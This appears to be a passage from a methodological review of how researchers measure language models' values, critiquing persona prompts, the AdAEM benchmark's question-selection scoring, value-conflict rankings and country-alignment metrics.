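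The researchers compared this map with one based on 53,472 people from 49 cultural groups. They lined the two up as closely as possible, then added the squared distances between matching points. A sum of zero would mean the aligned maps matched exactly.

With the basic prompt, the model only rated how much each described person was like itself. The other prompts also gave it a persona. One supplied a name such as "Ms. Garcia", another supplied an age, gender, occupation and hobby, and a third supplied a short description of a person that the model had written earlier. The "value anchor" prompt ended with "Answer as a person that is" and a phrase such as "obeying all rules and laws". The table shows the misfit to the human map at temperature 0.7.

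| Model | Basic | Name | Demographic details | Written persona | Value anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.88 | 0.28 | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.64 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.17 |

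The value anchor had the lowest misfit in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and temperature. It tied with the written persona in another, and the demographic prompt had a lower misfit in the remaining one, which used Gemma 2 27B.

Rozen and colleagues say the basic prompt did so badly because the models' answers hardly varied between runs and items for the same value got inconsistent ratings. GPT-4 also ranked conformity to rules first, while people rank it 16th, and caring for close people 18th, while people rank it first. With most other combinations of model and prompt, the models ranked the values much as people do, often with a correlation above 0.8. A human-like ranking therefore doesn't imply human-like relations between the values.

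The first reason makes the result hard to interpret. Human correlations come from differences between thousands of people, but 300 runs of a basic prompt are more like one person filling in the same form 300 times. Correlating that person's small inconsistencies would probably not produce a circle either, even if their values were very coherent. The basic prompt's failure is good evidence that repeated runs can't replace a population, but weaker evidence that the models lacked organised values.

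### Does the circle belong to the model or the persona?

The value anchor worked because it changed the ratings of other values as well as the one it named. Ratings were highest for the anchored value, nearly as high for its neighbours and lowest for values on the opposite side. In five of the six models, the ratings followed a sine wave.

A wave like this is enough to produce a circle. Suppose a value at angle φ gets a score of cos(φ − α) when the anchor is at angle α. Over anchors spaced evenly around the circle, the correlation between two values at φ₁ and φ₂ is then

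r = cos(φ₁ − φ₂)

When ten values are evenly spaced around Schwartz's circle, neighbours correlate at 0.81 and opposites at −1. So the variation between runs came from the researchers' choice of anchors from all around the circle. The models linked each anchored value to the other 18, which the prompt did not mention.

That connection is real knowledge, and there is some evidence of it inside a model. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) compared directions in a model's internal activations for values it expresses unprompted and values it is prompted to express. What the two kinds of direction shared was arranged much like Schwartz's circle, but what differed between them was not. A model can know how values relate without holding any of them, though. *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items* looks for the same structure in numerical representations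 of the questionnaire's wording, without using anyone's answers.

In an earlier version of their paper, Rozen and colleagues concluded that models "cannot be treated as 'individuals'" with coherent priorities, but that suitable prompts can create a population of coherent personas. There is much stronger evidence for the claim about personas than for the first claim. Newer models also follow personas closely. In *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, ten models argued from opposing roles, such as a security official and a civil-rights activist in a dispute over surveillance. In 93 of 100 combinations of model and value, the value's score was highest in the role that favoured it, lower without a role and lowest in the role that opposed it.

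The structure in the value-anchor runs therefore probably comes from the personas and the models' general knowledge of values. It shows that the questionnaire can detect coherent differences when they exist, but it reveals little about how models differ, because all six produced much the same circle. To find out whether the models' own values form a circle, a researcher could give the PVQ-RR to several dozen models without personas, treat each model as one respondent and correlate the centred scores. Models from the same company might resemble each other, so the sample would need to include models from many developers.

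### Which values models confuse

Ten scores are separate measurements only if whoever assigns the values can also tell them apart. Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026), in *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, tested this with 1,000 short Russian texts about everyday situations, 100 for each Schwartz value. They started from 70,649 texts and kept only those that two language models had labelled with the same value. Two people then labelled each selected text independently. At least one of them agreed with the models' label for 95.0% of the texts, and both agreed for 61.1%.

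In 21 runs, instruction-tuned models read each text and named, in order, the three values the text most clearly expressed. The prompt listed the values without defining them. One run produced too many invalid answers, so the main results come from the other 20. The first choice was correct 68.3% of the time, compared with 10% by guessing, and the correct value was among the top three 89.2% of the time. Gemma-4-26B did best; its first choice was correct 85.9% of the time.

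Ambiguous texts explain only a little of this. On the texts where both people had confirmed the label, the models' first choices were still correct only 70.6% of the time. Across all the texts, individual people matched the label in 78.1% of their judgments.

In about half of the mistakes (50.9%), models chose a value next to the correct one on the circle. Chetvergov and colleagues estimated that this share would have been 24.4% if the wrong answers had reflected only each model's general tendency to choose certain labels. Eight confusions recurred across models. The table shows four pairs of values, with the share of each value's texts that models assigned to the other.

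| Value in the text | Models' answer | Share | Reverse mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism | Benevolence | 29.5% | 2.9% |
| Stimulation | Hedonism | 18.2% | 14.5% |
| Conformity | Security | 16.5% | 1.9% |
| Tradition | Conformity | 13.7% | 2.3% |

Models mistook stimulation for hedonism and hedonism for stimulation, as one might expect when the boundary between two values is blurry. The other mistakes mostly went one way. Models often read a demand that everyone be treated fairly as kindness between individuals, a rule as the safety it brings, and an inherited custom as obedience. They also tended to read protective control as power.

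One-way mistakes distort a profile because they don't cancel out. Each value was correct for 10% of the texts, but universalism made up only 5.8% of the models' answers and tradition 6.7%. If these models had been scoring a chatbot's replies, the same results would have made the chatbot seem to care less about universalism than about most other values. The distortion remained after combining the ten values into Schwartz's four broader groups, with openness to change 4.9 percentage points too high and conservation 3.0 points too low.

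How often each mistake occurred depended heavily on the model. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B labelled 80% of the universalism texts as benevolence, while Gemma-4-26B had low rates of most of the common confusions. Definitions or examples in the prompt might have improved every model's labelling, and the results might differ in other languages.

### Recognising a value and holding it

These mistakes don't show what the models value, because Chetvergov and colleagues asked which value a text expressed, not whether the models agreed with it. A model can recognise tradition perfectly and still rate it as the least important value. It can also argue that strangers deserve the same medical care as friends and then mislabel the argument as benevolence.

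Poor recognition nevertheless limits what a profile can contain. The effect is most direct when a model does the scoring, because texts about universalism then raise the benevolence score. Assigning one item to several values can also distort scores. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, all five models that labelled survey questions linked the importance of friends to both stimulation and conformity. Anyone who rates friends highly would score higher on both, although the two values lie on conflicting sides of the circle.

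Recognition may also matter when a model describes itself. If it treats items about universalism and benevolence as the same kind of kindness, it will rate them alike, and the two scores will give the same information. This confusion is probably less common on the PVQ than in the Russian texts, because PVQ items state quite openly what matters to the person.

Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, found that models can tell from the wording of established questionnaires which value or trait an item targets. When they rewrote the items to make the target less obvious, the models' ratings of items for the same value or trait became less consistent, so some of the original consistency came from recognising the target.

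Song and colleagues also measured the probability that eight open models assigned to ready-made replies to real users' questions. They linked replies to values using data from 681 people, who had completed a values questionnaire and rated how similar each reply was to their own thinking. Replies that expressed the same value did not get consistent scores from the models. A reply's probability also depends on its length and style, which may have hidden some agreement. Even so, if a model's scores on PVQ items agree only when the wording reveals the value, their alpha mostly measures how well the model recognises the topic.

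## Questions on which models agree, and questions written to divide them

A probe can avoid every fault described so far and still give all models the same profile. If a researcher asks ten assistants whether it is good to help people and wrong to harm them, all ten will probably say yes, whatever the wording and the order of the options. The result has no noise and describes the models as a group, but it contains no information about how they differ.

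### Items without variance

Suppose a share p of the models endorses a yes-or-no statement. The variance of their answers is

p × (1 − p)

An item's variance is 0.25 when the models split evenly, 0.09 when nine in ten agree, and zero when they all do. Variance also determines how many pairs of models the item can separate. Ten models form 45 pairs. If the models split evenly, 25 of those pairs differ in their answers. If one model disagrees with the rest, 9 pairs differ, and if all agree, none do. Adding unanimous items makes a questionnaire longer without separating any more pairs.

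Ratings at the top of the scale, as in the previous section's example, cause the same problem, known as a ceiling effect. Two models might both rate security 6 out of 6, even though one would accept identity checks in every shop to prevent a few thefts and the other would accept them only to prevent serious violence.

The same logic applies to tests of a single model. Psychometricians measure how much one answer reveals about a respondent by the item's Fisher information. Jiang, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Raising the Bar*, build on adaptive testing, which picks each new question to maximise

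information = c² × p × (1 − p)

Here p is the probability that this model gives an acceptable answer, and c is how sharply the question distinguishes models that differ slightly in their inclination to give one. With the same c, a question that the model answers acceptably 99% of the time provides about one twenty-fifth as much information as one it answers acceptably half the time.

Jiang and colleagues' method, GETA, generates new questions to suit each model instead of drawing on a fixed pool, because fixed tests can leak into training data or become too easy. They report that its results agree better with models' performance on unseen questions.

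GETA solves only part of the problem. *Raising the Bar* scores each reply as consistent with human values or not, so every question needs a right answer. This scoring can show that one model is easier to push into a harmful reply than another, but not that one model gives more weight to tradition and another to novelty, since neither priority is a mistake.

### Shared values or a blind probe

Models with identical profiles may really share the values in question, since developers train most assistants to be helpful, honest and harmless. Or the models may differ in ways that the questions are too blunt to detect.

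Yao, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *AdAEM*, mostly take the second view. They argue that generic questions capture only the safety values that models share. In one of their examples, DeepSeek and GPT-4 both favour investing in firefighting equipment, which reveals little about either model's values. They also find it implausible that GPT-4 and GLM-4, a Chinese model, have almost the same orientation. This argument is weak on its own, because it assumes that models from different countries hold different values, which is what the probe is supposed to test.

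They have stronger evidence from the Schwartz Value Survey, on which all the models they compared showed similar preferences for power and universalism, two values that conflict in Schwartz's theory. A habit of rating everything highly would produce this pattern and a real set of priorities probably wouldn't, so the questionnaire does seem to be missing something here.

A researcher can decide between the two readings by testing the probe on the positive control described earlier, a set of models trained to hold different values. If the probe misses those differences, identical profiles of commercial models are very little evidence that those models share values.

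The researcher can also replace general endorsements with trade-offs. A question might ask whether a city should give up a given amount of privacy for a given fall in crime, with the amounts varied, rather than whether security matters. Models that endorse the same values will switch from yes to no at about the same point if they also share priorities, but often at different points if they don't. If two models agreed on all 300 trade-offs drawn at random from a large collection, the researcher could be 95% confident that they disagree on no more than about 1% of the collection. That would be good evidence that they share values, at least on the topics in the collection.

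*AI Safety at the Frontier* (2025), a selection of recent research papers, highlights a finding that language models develop more coherent value systems as they get larger. This is not evidence that different models' values are converging. A coherent model that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C, but another coherent model can rank all three in the opposite order. Larger models could therefore become more coherent while their values move further apart. To show convergence, researchers have to compare the rankings of different models and find that the distance between them shrinks.

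The moral stories that Huang and colleagues used, described earlier, give more direct evidence on this question. Even with letter and wording preferences largely cancelled out, different models agreed strongly in their raw verdicts, but each model's centred profile was still recognisable. Both readings may therefore be partly right, with the models sharing a broad pattern and generic questions hiding the remaining differences.

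### How AdAEM writes questions

AdAEM is a procedure that searches for questions on which models express different values. It starts from 1,535 general questions, such as whether we need a better migration policy. Yao and colleagues derived these from a collection of arguments about public controversies and from psychological questionnaires. Language models then turn such questions into more specific ones by adding facts about a place, a law or an event.

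Each candidate question x gets a score:

score(x) = JSD(P₁, …, P_K) + (β / K) × Σᵢ JSD(Q, Pᵢ)

Pᵢ is the distribution of values that model i expresses when it answers the question, K is the number of models, and Q is the distribution of values in the question itself. The first term extends the Jensen-Shannon divergence from two distributions to K of them:

JSD(P₁, …, P_K) = Σᵢ αᵢ Σᵥ Pᵢ(v) ln(Pᵢ(v) / M(v))

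M is the weighted average of all the models' distributions, with weights αᵢ that add up to 1. The term is zero when all models express the same values. With equal weights, it reaches its maximum, ln K, when no two models share a value.

The second term rewards questions that models answer with values the question did not contain, because a question can itself put values into the answers. If a question asks whether schools should protect old customs, for example, almost any reply will mention tradition, whatever the model's priorities. Yao and colleagues set β to 1, which gives this term a lot of influence.

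The table shows the scores for four equally weighted models, assuming that the question and each answer express exactly one value.

| Values in the four answers | First term | Second term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All express the question's value | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All express the same other value | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Two express the question's value, two express another | 0.69 | 0.35 | 1.04 |
| Two express one other value, two express a different one | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.39 |
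| All express different values, none of them the question's | 1.39 | 0.69 | 2.08 |

In the second row, the models agree completely, but the question still gets a third of the highest score in the table. A high score alone therefore doesn't show that a question divides the models. Publishing the two terms separately would be safer.

To make the second term easier to optimise, Yao and colleagues replace the divergence with total variation, which they mistakenly treat as a lower bound on it. For splits of 60–40 and 50–50, for example, total variation is 0.1 but the divergence is about 0.005. The error probably does little harm, because the divergence is always at least half the square of total variation, so a question that increases total variation still raises the minimum possible divergence.

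### Answering, rewriting and choosing topics

The search for better questions alternates between two steps. In the first, the models answer a fixed question, and the procedure favours answers that clearly express some value, fit the topic, and differ from the other models' answers in both values and content. In the second, a language model rewrites the question while the answers stay fixed. A good rewrite makes each model's distinctive answer a natural reply, and one that other models are unlikely to give.

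This process involves no retraining. The language model doing the rewriting receives the question, the other models' main points, the values a classifier found in them, and the current score. It first suggests improvements and then writes a new version. The procedure can calculate the probabilities in the formulas directly for open models, but for closed ones it has to approximate them with classifiers and measures of how well a text fits its topic.

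To save money, four cheaper models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, do the refining. Nine models then score the results: the same four plus GPT-4-Turbo, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Mistral Large, GLM-4 and Llama 3.3 70B.

AdAEM also has to decide which topics deserve more attention. It treats this as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who faces a row of slot machines and doesn't know which pays best. The gambler has to balance playing the machine that has paid well so far against trying the others. In each round, AdAEM chooses the topic with the highest value of

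Q̄ + √(2 ln B / C)

where Q̄ is the average score of the questions that the topic has produced, C is how often the procedure has chosen the topic, and B is the total number of rounds. With 1,500 rounds, the second part adds 3.8 to a topic's priority after one visit and 1.2 after ten, so the procedure gradually loses interest in topics that keep producing low scores.

Yao and colleagues report that the search concentrates on fewer topics over time, which raises scores but may reduce the variety of questions. Their main settings don't quite fit this description, because they specify 1,500 rounds for 1,535 topics and the procedure tries every new topic before returning to an old one. A single run with those settings would end before any topic was repeated. They also ran several experiments, some with OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini writing questions, and the concentration presumably comes from runs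 with other settings.

The finished benchmark has 12,310 questions, which refer to 106 countries. One example is "Is the anti-war protest in Germany against arms shipments to Ukraine justified?"

### From reasons to scores

Yao and colleagues used the benchmark to profile 16 models. For each question, the model takes a position (yes, no or neutral) and gives three reasons in order of importance. GPT-4o then decides whether each reason reflects each of the ten Schwartz values. An answer counts as expressing a value if at least one of its three reasons reflects it.

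The model's position does not affect the score. Yao and colleagues argue that values show more clearly in reasons than in verdicts, which is plausible, since two people can oppose the same law for very different reasons. But ignoring the position can also hide the difference that a dilemma is supposed to reveal. Suppose a question asks whether a city should install facial recognition cameras. One model answers yes because they deter crime, while acknowledging that they restrict personal freedom. Another answers no because of the lost freedom, while acknowledging the deterrence. Both answers count as expressing security and self-direction, so the two models get identical labels. The order of the reasons would distinguish them, but the scoring discards it.

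The labels seem fairly accurate. GPT-4o scored about 93% on 1,920 test cases similar to the benchmark and about 87% on some 14,000 texts from other sources. To build the set of 1,920, Yao and colleagues had other language models label the cases first, kept those on which the models were confident and agreed, and then checked them by hand. This probably removed many ambiguous texts, such as those between universalism and benevolence, so accuracy on the benchmark itself may be lower than 93%.

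TrueSkill, the rating system described earlier, then combines the labels from all the questions. Each model's final score on a value is its win rate against the other models, so it depends on which models are in the sample. If all the models expressed benevolence equally often, they would get the same middling score, whether they expressed it in nearly every answer or almost never.

Win rates can also make small differences look large. Suppose one model expresses tradition in 20% of its answers and another, independently, in 10%. If a question counts as a contest only when exactly one model expresses tradition, the first model wins 69% of the contests. If the shares are 2% and 1%, it still wins 67%. Differences of ten percentage points and one point give almost the same win rate, so researchers should also report how often each model expresses a value.

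### How AdAEM compares with older probes

Yao and colleagues compared GPT-4-Turbo, Mistral Large, Llama 3.3 70B and GLM-4 on four benchmarks. The Schwartz Value Survey gave the models very similar profiles across all ten values. On ValueBench, which draws on 44 psychological questionnaires, scores differed from value to value but didn't distinguish the models. The ValueDCG results showed almost no variation, but that benchmark mainly tests whether a model understands human values, so one wouldn't expect it to reveal different priorities. Only AdAEM showed clear differences between the models.

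Some of that contrast may come from the scoring. A win rate against other models removes whatever the models have in common, which can reveal a signature in data that looks uniform, as it did with the moral stories. A fair test would be to ask the models the 1,535 starting questions in the same format, label the reasons in the same way and calculate win rates from them. Any remaining gap between those profiles and AdAEM's would be due to the rewritten questions.

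Social scientists compared AdAEM's questions with general ones written by people. They agreed closely with each other, rating AdAEM's questions 6.7% higher for reasonableness and 31.6% higher for bringing out value differences. Their ratings are a useful sign that the questions make sense, but the raters were predicting how models would respond, and only the models' answers can confirm those predictions.

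To test reliability, Yao and colleagues divided the questions at random into five parts and scored each part separately. Cronbach's alpha was 0.90, which they describe as good. If this is the standardised version from the previous section, the average correlation between the parts is about 0.64. This is less impressive than it first appears, because each part contains almost 2,500 questions. Two researchers using different fifths of the benchmark could get noticeably different scores. The full set is more reliable, but the test doesn't show how changing the instructions would affect scores, because every part used the same ones.

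They also sampled several answers from DeepSeek-V3 to each of 800 questions. The texts were very similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.95 between their numerical representations. Their value labels had a Jaccard similarity of 0.86, which gives a noise floor for this one model. Jaccard similarity is the number of labels two answers share divided by the number that appear in either, so 0.86 corresponds to sharing about six labels out of seven.

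In the most direct check on validity, Yao and colleagues primed o3-mini by instructing it to favour a particular value, then measured its profile again. Across four values, the target value's score rose by 31%, the scores of opposing values fell by 58%, and those of values in the same broader group rose by 17%. These directions match Schwartz's theory, so the classifier and the rating system can detect a difference when an instruction creates one.

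Like the role-playing tests described earlier, this is weaker evidence about models that haven't been given such instructions. A model that has just been told to favour security will mention it often, and the classifier works by detecting such mentions.

Yao and colleagues give one example of using value scores to predict models' positions. o3-mini scored 98.8 on tradition and Llama 3.1 8B scored 49.06, and the two took different positions on a new question about whether progressive teaching might undermine long-established practices in primary schools. The result is encouraging, but two models could easily differ by chance on a single question with only a few possible positions. A convincing test would predict the positions of all 16 models on many new questions.

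### What selection does to a difference

The main objection to AdAEM is that it finds disagreement between models because it selects questions on which they disagree. Suppose two models give conflicting advice on 2% of the questions people ask them. A search that keeps mostly such questions could produce a benchmark on which they conflict 80% of the time. Both figures would be correct, but a reader who saw only the second would greatly overestimate how much it matters which model people use.

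Yao and colleagues acknowledge that models may share some values, but they focus on differences because they think existing benchmarks already measure shared values well enough and people choosing between models need to know how they differ. These are good reasons to build such a benchmark, but they don't make the size of the differences it finds representative. A profile from AdAEM should therefore come with results from questions that weren't selected for disagreement.

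Selection can also pick up chance differences. As an earlier section showed, choosing the largest gaps makes two identical models look different, and the problem gets worse with more models and fewer answers. Suppose nine identical models each mention security in half of their answers to a question. If each model answers once, the chance that all nine agree is 0.4%, so the question will almost always seem to divide them. Collecting fresh answers to the selected questions, as recommended earlier, would expose such cases.

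New answers from the same models are not enough, however, because some questions may depend on a peculiarity of the models used in the search. All four models in the main comparison belong to the group of nine that scored the questions, so that comparison shows AdAEM at its best. Eleven models, including o1 and o3-mini, wrote or scored questions, so at least five of the 16 in the full evaluation probably did neither. A simple check would be to compare how well the questions separate those models with how well they separate the others. If they separate both groups about equally well, the questions capture differences that exist beyond the models used to find them.

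Models can disagree for reasons other than their values, even when the disagreement is real, repeatable and present in new models. AdAEM uses models with different training dates to find recent topics. If a question concerns an event that one model knows about and another doesn't, their reasons may differ because of what they know. *Value Compass Leaderboard*, a talk about a platform that generates questions for new models in a similar way, raises the related problem of how to be sure that researchers are measuring a model's values and not its knowledge about values. The talk presents generated questions as part of the solution, but it also describes probing a model's "knowledge boundary", which could produce differences that come from knowledge.

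A researcher could address this by including the relevant facts in the question, so that all models start with the same information. If the disagreement disappears, it was probably about knowledge. Adding facts might also introduce values, which AdAEM's second term is meant to prevent, so a neutral summary would be better than an argument for one side.

The results are also limited because the questions are in English, as Yao and colleagues note. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the profiles probably don't describe current models. Rerunning the procedure with newer models also changes the questions, so if a later version of a model gets a different profile, the difference could come from the model or the questions. Tracking a model over time therefore requires keeping some questions fixed.

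### Scenarios with two values in conflict

Researchers can avoid unanimous answers by writing requests in which a model can't fully satisfy two values at once, without having to search for disagreement. Such requests test what a model does when principles in its developer's published specification for its behavior conflict. Zhang and colleagues built a large set of them in 2025. In a post on the forum LessWrong, a researcher named Tim describes and reanalyses their data, which cover 43,960 questions and 3,302 values that Claude expresses in real conversations.

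In one question, a volunteer on a cold case asks how police recover deleted files from a suspect's hard drive. The question sets "legal justice" against "experience sharing", and its wording favours legal justice. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to give technical guidance and recommended working with the police. Its answer scored 2 out of 6 for legal justice and 0 for experience sharing, so legal justice won, although the answer expressed little of either value.

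Tim treated each question as a contest between its two values and fitted a Bradley-Terry model for every language model. He added a term for questions that favour one side, which amounts to

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(θ(B) − θ(A) − d))

where d is positive if the wording favours A and negative if it favours B. This matters because otherwise a value could rank highly only because many questions were written to bring it out.

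He then repeatedly fitted the model to 90% of the contests and used it to predict the rest. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time. The predictions were correct 88.1% of the time for Grok-4 and 85.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only 63.9% for GPT-4o, 62.6% for o3 and 62.4% for o4-mini.

A model can have stable priorities even when its ranking predicts its choices with low accuracy. If it favours the stronger value 60% of the time in every contest, even a perfect ranking can't predict more than 60% of the outcomes. The rankings also rest on little data, since 43,960 contests between 3,302 values give each value only about 27 on average. High accuracy doesn't guarantee that the rankings can tell the models apart, since every model might have the same ranking.

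In this case, the rankings differed between models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked copyright protection very high and Grok-4 did not, and their rankings were negatively correlated overall. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that all assistants have the same priorities when questions involve real trade-offs. But it may not show thousands of separate differences in values. If one model often declines or holds back and another usually complies, restraint will rank above many other values for the first model and below them for the second. A single difference in willingness to comply could therefore affect the whole ranking.

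The differences partly carried over to longer conversations. Tim used Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic in which one AI agent questions another model over several turns and a grader scores the transcript. Claude Opus 4.5 chose 20 pairs of values on which the rankings predicted large disagreements, and Tim tested each pair four times with the four models whose contests had been easiest to predict. For individual models, the higher-ranked value tended to win in these conversations too. The rankings also predicted which of two models would favour a value more strongly, but only for some pairs of models.

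The rankings predicted the conversations better when the gap was larger. Grok-4 ranked "dramatic craft" above "narrative restraint" by 7.10 units, which corresponds to a 99.9% chance of winning. For GPT-4.1-mini, whose rankings predicted the conversations less well, the gap was 1.73 units, or 85%. Tim deliberately used large predicted differences, so ordinary ones would probably predict conversations less reliably. He calls the work limited and exploratory, and with only four conversations per pair, chance could have had a large effect on the results.

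Conflict scenarios can also fail to separate models when a firm rule decides the outcome. Tim rewrote borderline requests to appeal to values a model ranked highly, such as "academic excellence" for Grok-4. Overall, this did not make the models less likely to refuse. He suggests that training can create something like hard rules, which override other values when a model decides whether to refuse. If so, two models with quite different priorities could both refuse the same request, just as they would give the same answer to a generic question about harm.

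A shorter list of values would make such probes more precise. Tim points to LitmusValues, a 2025 project by Chiu and colleagues that focuses on safety-relevant values and uses a set of scenarios called AIRiskDilemmas. If Zhang and colleagues' questions covered 20 values instead of 3,302, each value would appear in about 4,400 contests, and its rank would be far more certain. But broad categories can hide disagreement, as a single universalism score did in the previous section.

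## Tests against country context and value-based actions

The methods so far compare profiles with each other, but researchers can also check a profile against something outside the questionnaire. Using their 206 WVS questions, Shen and colleagues tested whether a model's profile moves towards a country's survey answers when the prompt names that country, and whether the profile agrees with how the model rates actions in everyday situations.

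### Naming a country in the prompt

Shen and colleagues chose six countries from different cultural groups on the Inglehart-Welzel map: the United States, Germany, Czechia, China, Mexico and Egypt. They asked the models each question with and without a persona that included the country. Three prompts, three versions of the answer options and six countries made 54 combinations per question. They averaged the results to reduce the influence of format.

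To compare a model's profile p with a country's answers q on a question with K options, they use

alignment = 1 − EMD(p, q) / (K − 1)

Moving all the answers one step along the scale gives an EMD of 1, so the largest possible EMD on a K-point scale is K − 1. Alignment is 1 if the distributions are identical, and 0 if the model always picks one end of the scale and everyone in the country picks the other. The gain from the persona is the EMD without it minus the EMD with it.

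The profile moved towards the country in 29 of the 30 combinations of ten models and three scoring methods. The exception was generated text from Llama 3.2 3B. In most models, the shift was largest with token logits. Generated text hardly changed in Falcon, Mistral and some larger models, such as Llama 3.1 70B.

Shen and colleagues conclude that the persona changed these models' underlying behaviour and that the text did not show the change. But the models sample their text from the same probabilities that are measured for the labels, so a gap between the label probabilities and the text suggests that some replies began with words other than a label or contained no valid answer. Users see only the text, so a shift in the label probabilities alone might not affect them.

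### A uniform profile can score well

A uniform profile contains no information, but it can still get a high alignment score. Suppose 50% of a country's people call something "very important", 30% "rather important", 15% "not very important" and 5% "not at all important". The EMD is the sum of the gaps between the country's cumulative shares and the profile's. These shares are 50%, 80% and 95% for the country and 25%, 50% and 75% for the uniform profile, so the EMD is 0.25 + 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.75.

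| Model's answers | EMD | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| 25% for each option | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Always "very important" | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Always "rather important" | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Half "very important", half "rather important" | 0.25 | 0.92 |
| Always "not at all important" | 2.25 | 0.25 |

The uniform profile gets the same score as a model that always gives the country's most common answer. No profile can score below 0.25 against this country, so a score of 0.75 is also less impressive than it looks.

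The uniform profile scores even higher against a country whose answers are more evenly divided. If the human answers are 30%, 25%, 25% and 20%, it scores 0.95, while a model that always gives the most common answer scores 0.55. As described earlier, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this pattern for groups of Americans. It also held for about 60 national populations in the WVS and Pew's international surveys.

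Measuring the gain instead of the score doesn't fully solve this. A model that always answers "not very important" without a persona has an alignment of 0.55 with the first country. If the persona only makes the model less certain, so that it spreads its answers evenly, alignment rises to 0.75. The gain of 0.20 would look like knowledge of the country.

A better score would give a uniform profile zero. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, use total variation (TV) for this:

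score = 100 × (1 − TV(human, model) / TV(human, uniform))

They divide by the average human-to-uniform distance over a whole dataset, because that distance can be zero on a single question. Applied directly to the example, the formula gives 0 for the uniform profile and −67 for the model that always answers "very important". Rescaling the EMD in the same way would give 0 for a uniform profile and 0.67 for a profile split between the top two answers.

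Many models do poorly on this stricter scale. Hu and colleagues tested 45 models on 20 datasets of human answers to moral dilemmas, economic choices and surveys. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8. Ten models scored below zero, including Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct at −12.0, although a country persona improved its alignment in Shen and colleagues' test. The tasks differ, since Hu and colleagues asked instruction-tuned models to estimate the percentages for a group instead of answering as a member of it. Even so, a profile can move in the right direction and still describe people less accurately than a uniform one. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may score higher.

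### The named country or people in general

Shen and colleagues average the gain over all six countries and compare each persona only with its own country, so their result doesn't show whether a persona from Egypt moves the profile towards Egypt in particular. If any persona made a model answer more like an ordinary survey respondent, alignment could rise for all six countries even if the six profiles were identical. A researcher could test this by comparing the profile for each persona with the survey answers of every country. If the personas have country-specific effects, the Egyptian persona should increase alignment with Egypt more than the other personas do.

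An earlier experiment, *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023), made the same before-and-after comparison by measuring how far GPT models lay from each country on the Inglehart-Welzel map, with and without the country named in the prompt. Naming a country can also leave gaps in a model's profile. When the prompt named Libya, GPT-3.5 Turbo refused to answer the question on homosexuality in all ten wordings, so it had no position on the map for that country.

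More recent evidence suggests that models distinguish between countries only weakly. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) uses a survey in which more than 25,000 people from 90 societies rated 150 scenarios, such as kissing or reading a newspaper in various settings. The researchers asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate each society's average ratings. The models' estimates varied less than half as much between societies as the real ratings did. The correlation between estimated and real ratings across societies, calculated for each scenario and then averaged, ranged from 0.23 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 0.33 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

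The models did better on kissing and flirting than on talking or reading a newspaper. Asking in the survey's local language raised the correlations by 0.04 to 0.12. But no model reproduced the difference between Algeria and Saudi Arabia in either English or Arabic. A model that has so little information about how two countries differ can't represent the difference accurately in a persona, although it may have more information about the political and religious questions in the WVS than about everyday manners.

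The size of the gain also depends on the model's default profile. When Eriksson and colleagues named no society, three of the four models had profiles closest to their own estimates for the United States, which was second closest for the fourth. Adding "American" to the prompt would therefore change little, even if the model knew the country well.

Results also depend on how a prompt signals a group. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compares four kinds of cue for a person's race and finds that cues for the same group produce different average results. Khan and colleagues list three assumptions that survey-based studies of culture often fail to check, one of which is that prompts can reliably steer a model. Shen and colleagues varied the question format extensively, but they might have found different gains if they had indicated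 the country in another way.

### Rating two opposed actions

For the test on actions, Shen and colleagues needed everyday situations in which people with different values would behave differently. They gave GPT-4-turbo a WVS question, two opposing answers and a few handwritten examples. The model wrote ten situations of 10 to 30 words about a character called PersonX. For each situation, it also wrote two actions, one reflecting each answer. The situations could not mention the question, and all actions had to be appropriate and ethical.

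GPT-4 then checked whether each situation was realistic and likely to lead to different actions, whether the value question was relevant to it, and whether each action was reasonable and implied the intended answer. Shen and colleagues kept only the scenarios that passed every check. Two other models rechecked 200 of these scenarios. Llama 3.1 70B agreed with GPT-4 at least 99.5% of the time on each criterion, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet between 90.5% and 98.5%. Claude disagreed with GPT-4, for example, on whether inheriting a large sum from a distant relative was realistic.

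These checks make obvious mistakes less likely, but all the checkers were language models, which may share assumptions about which value an action expresses. Shen and colleagues did not read every scenario themselves.

The tested models rated each action separately. Shen and colleagues then added up each model's answer probabilities at each end of the scale. If a model gives "very important" 45% and "rather important" 25%, the action that treats family as important gets a weight of 0.7 and the other action 0.3. They correlated these weights with the models' ratings of the actions.

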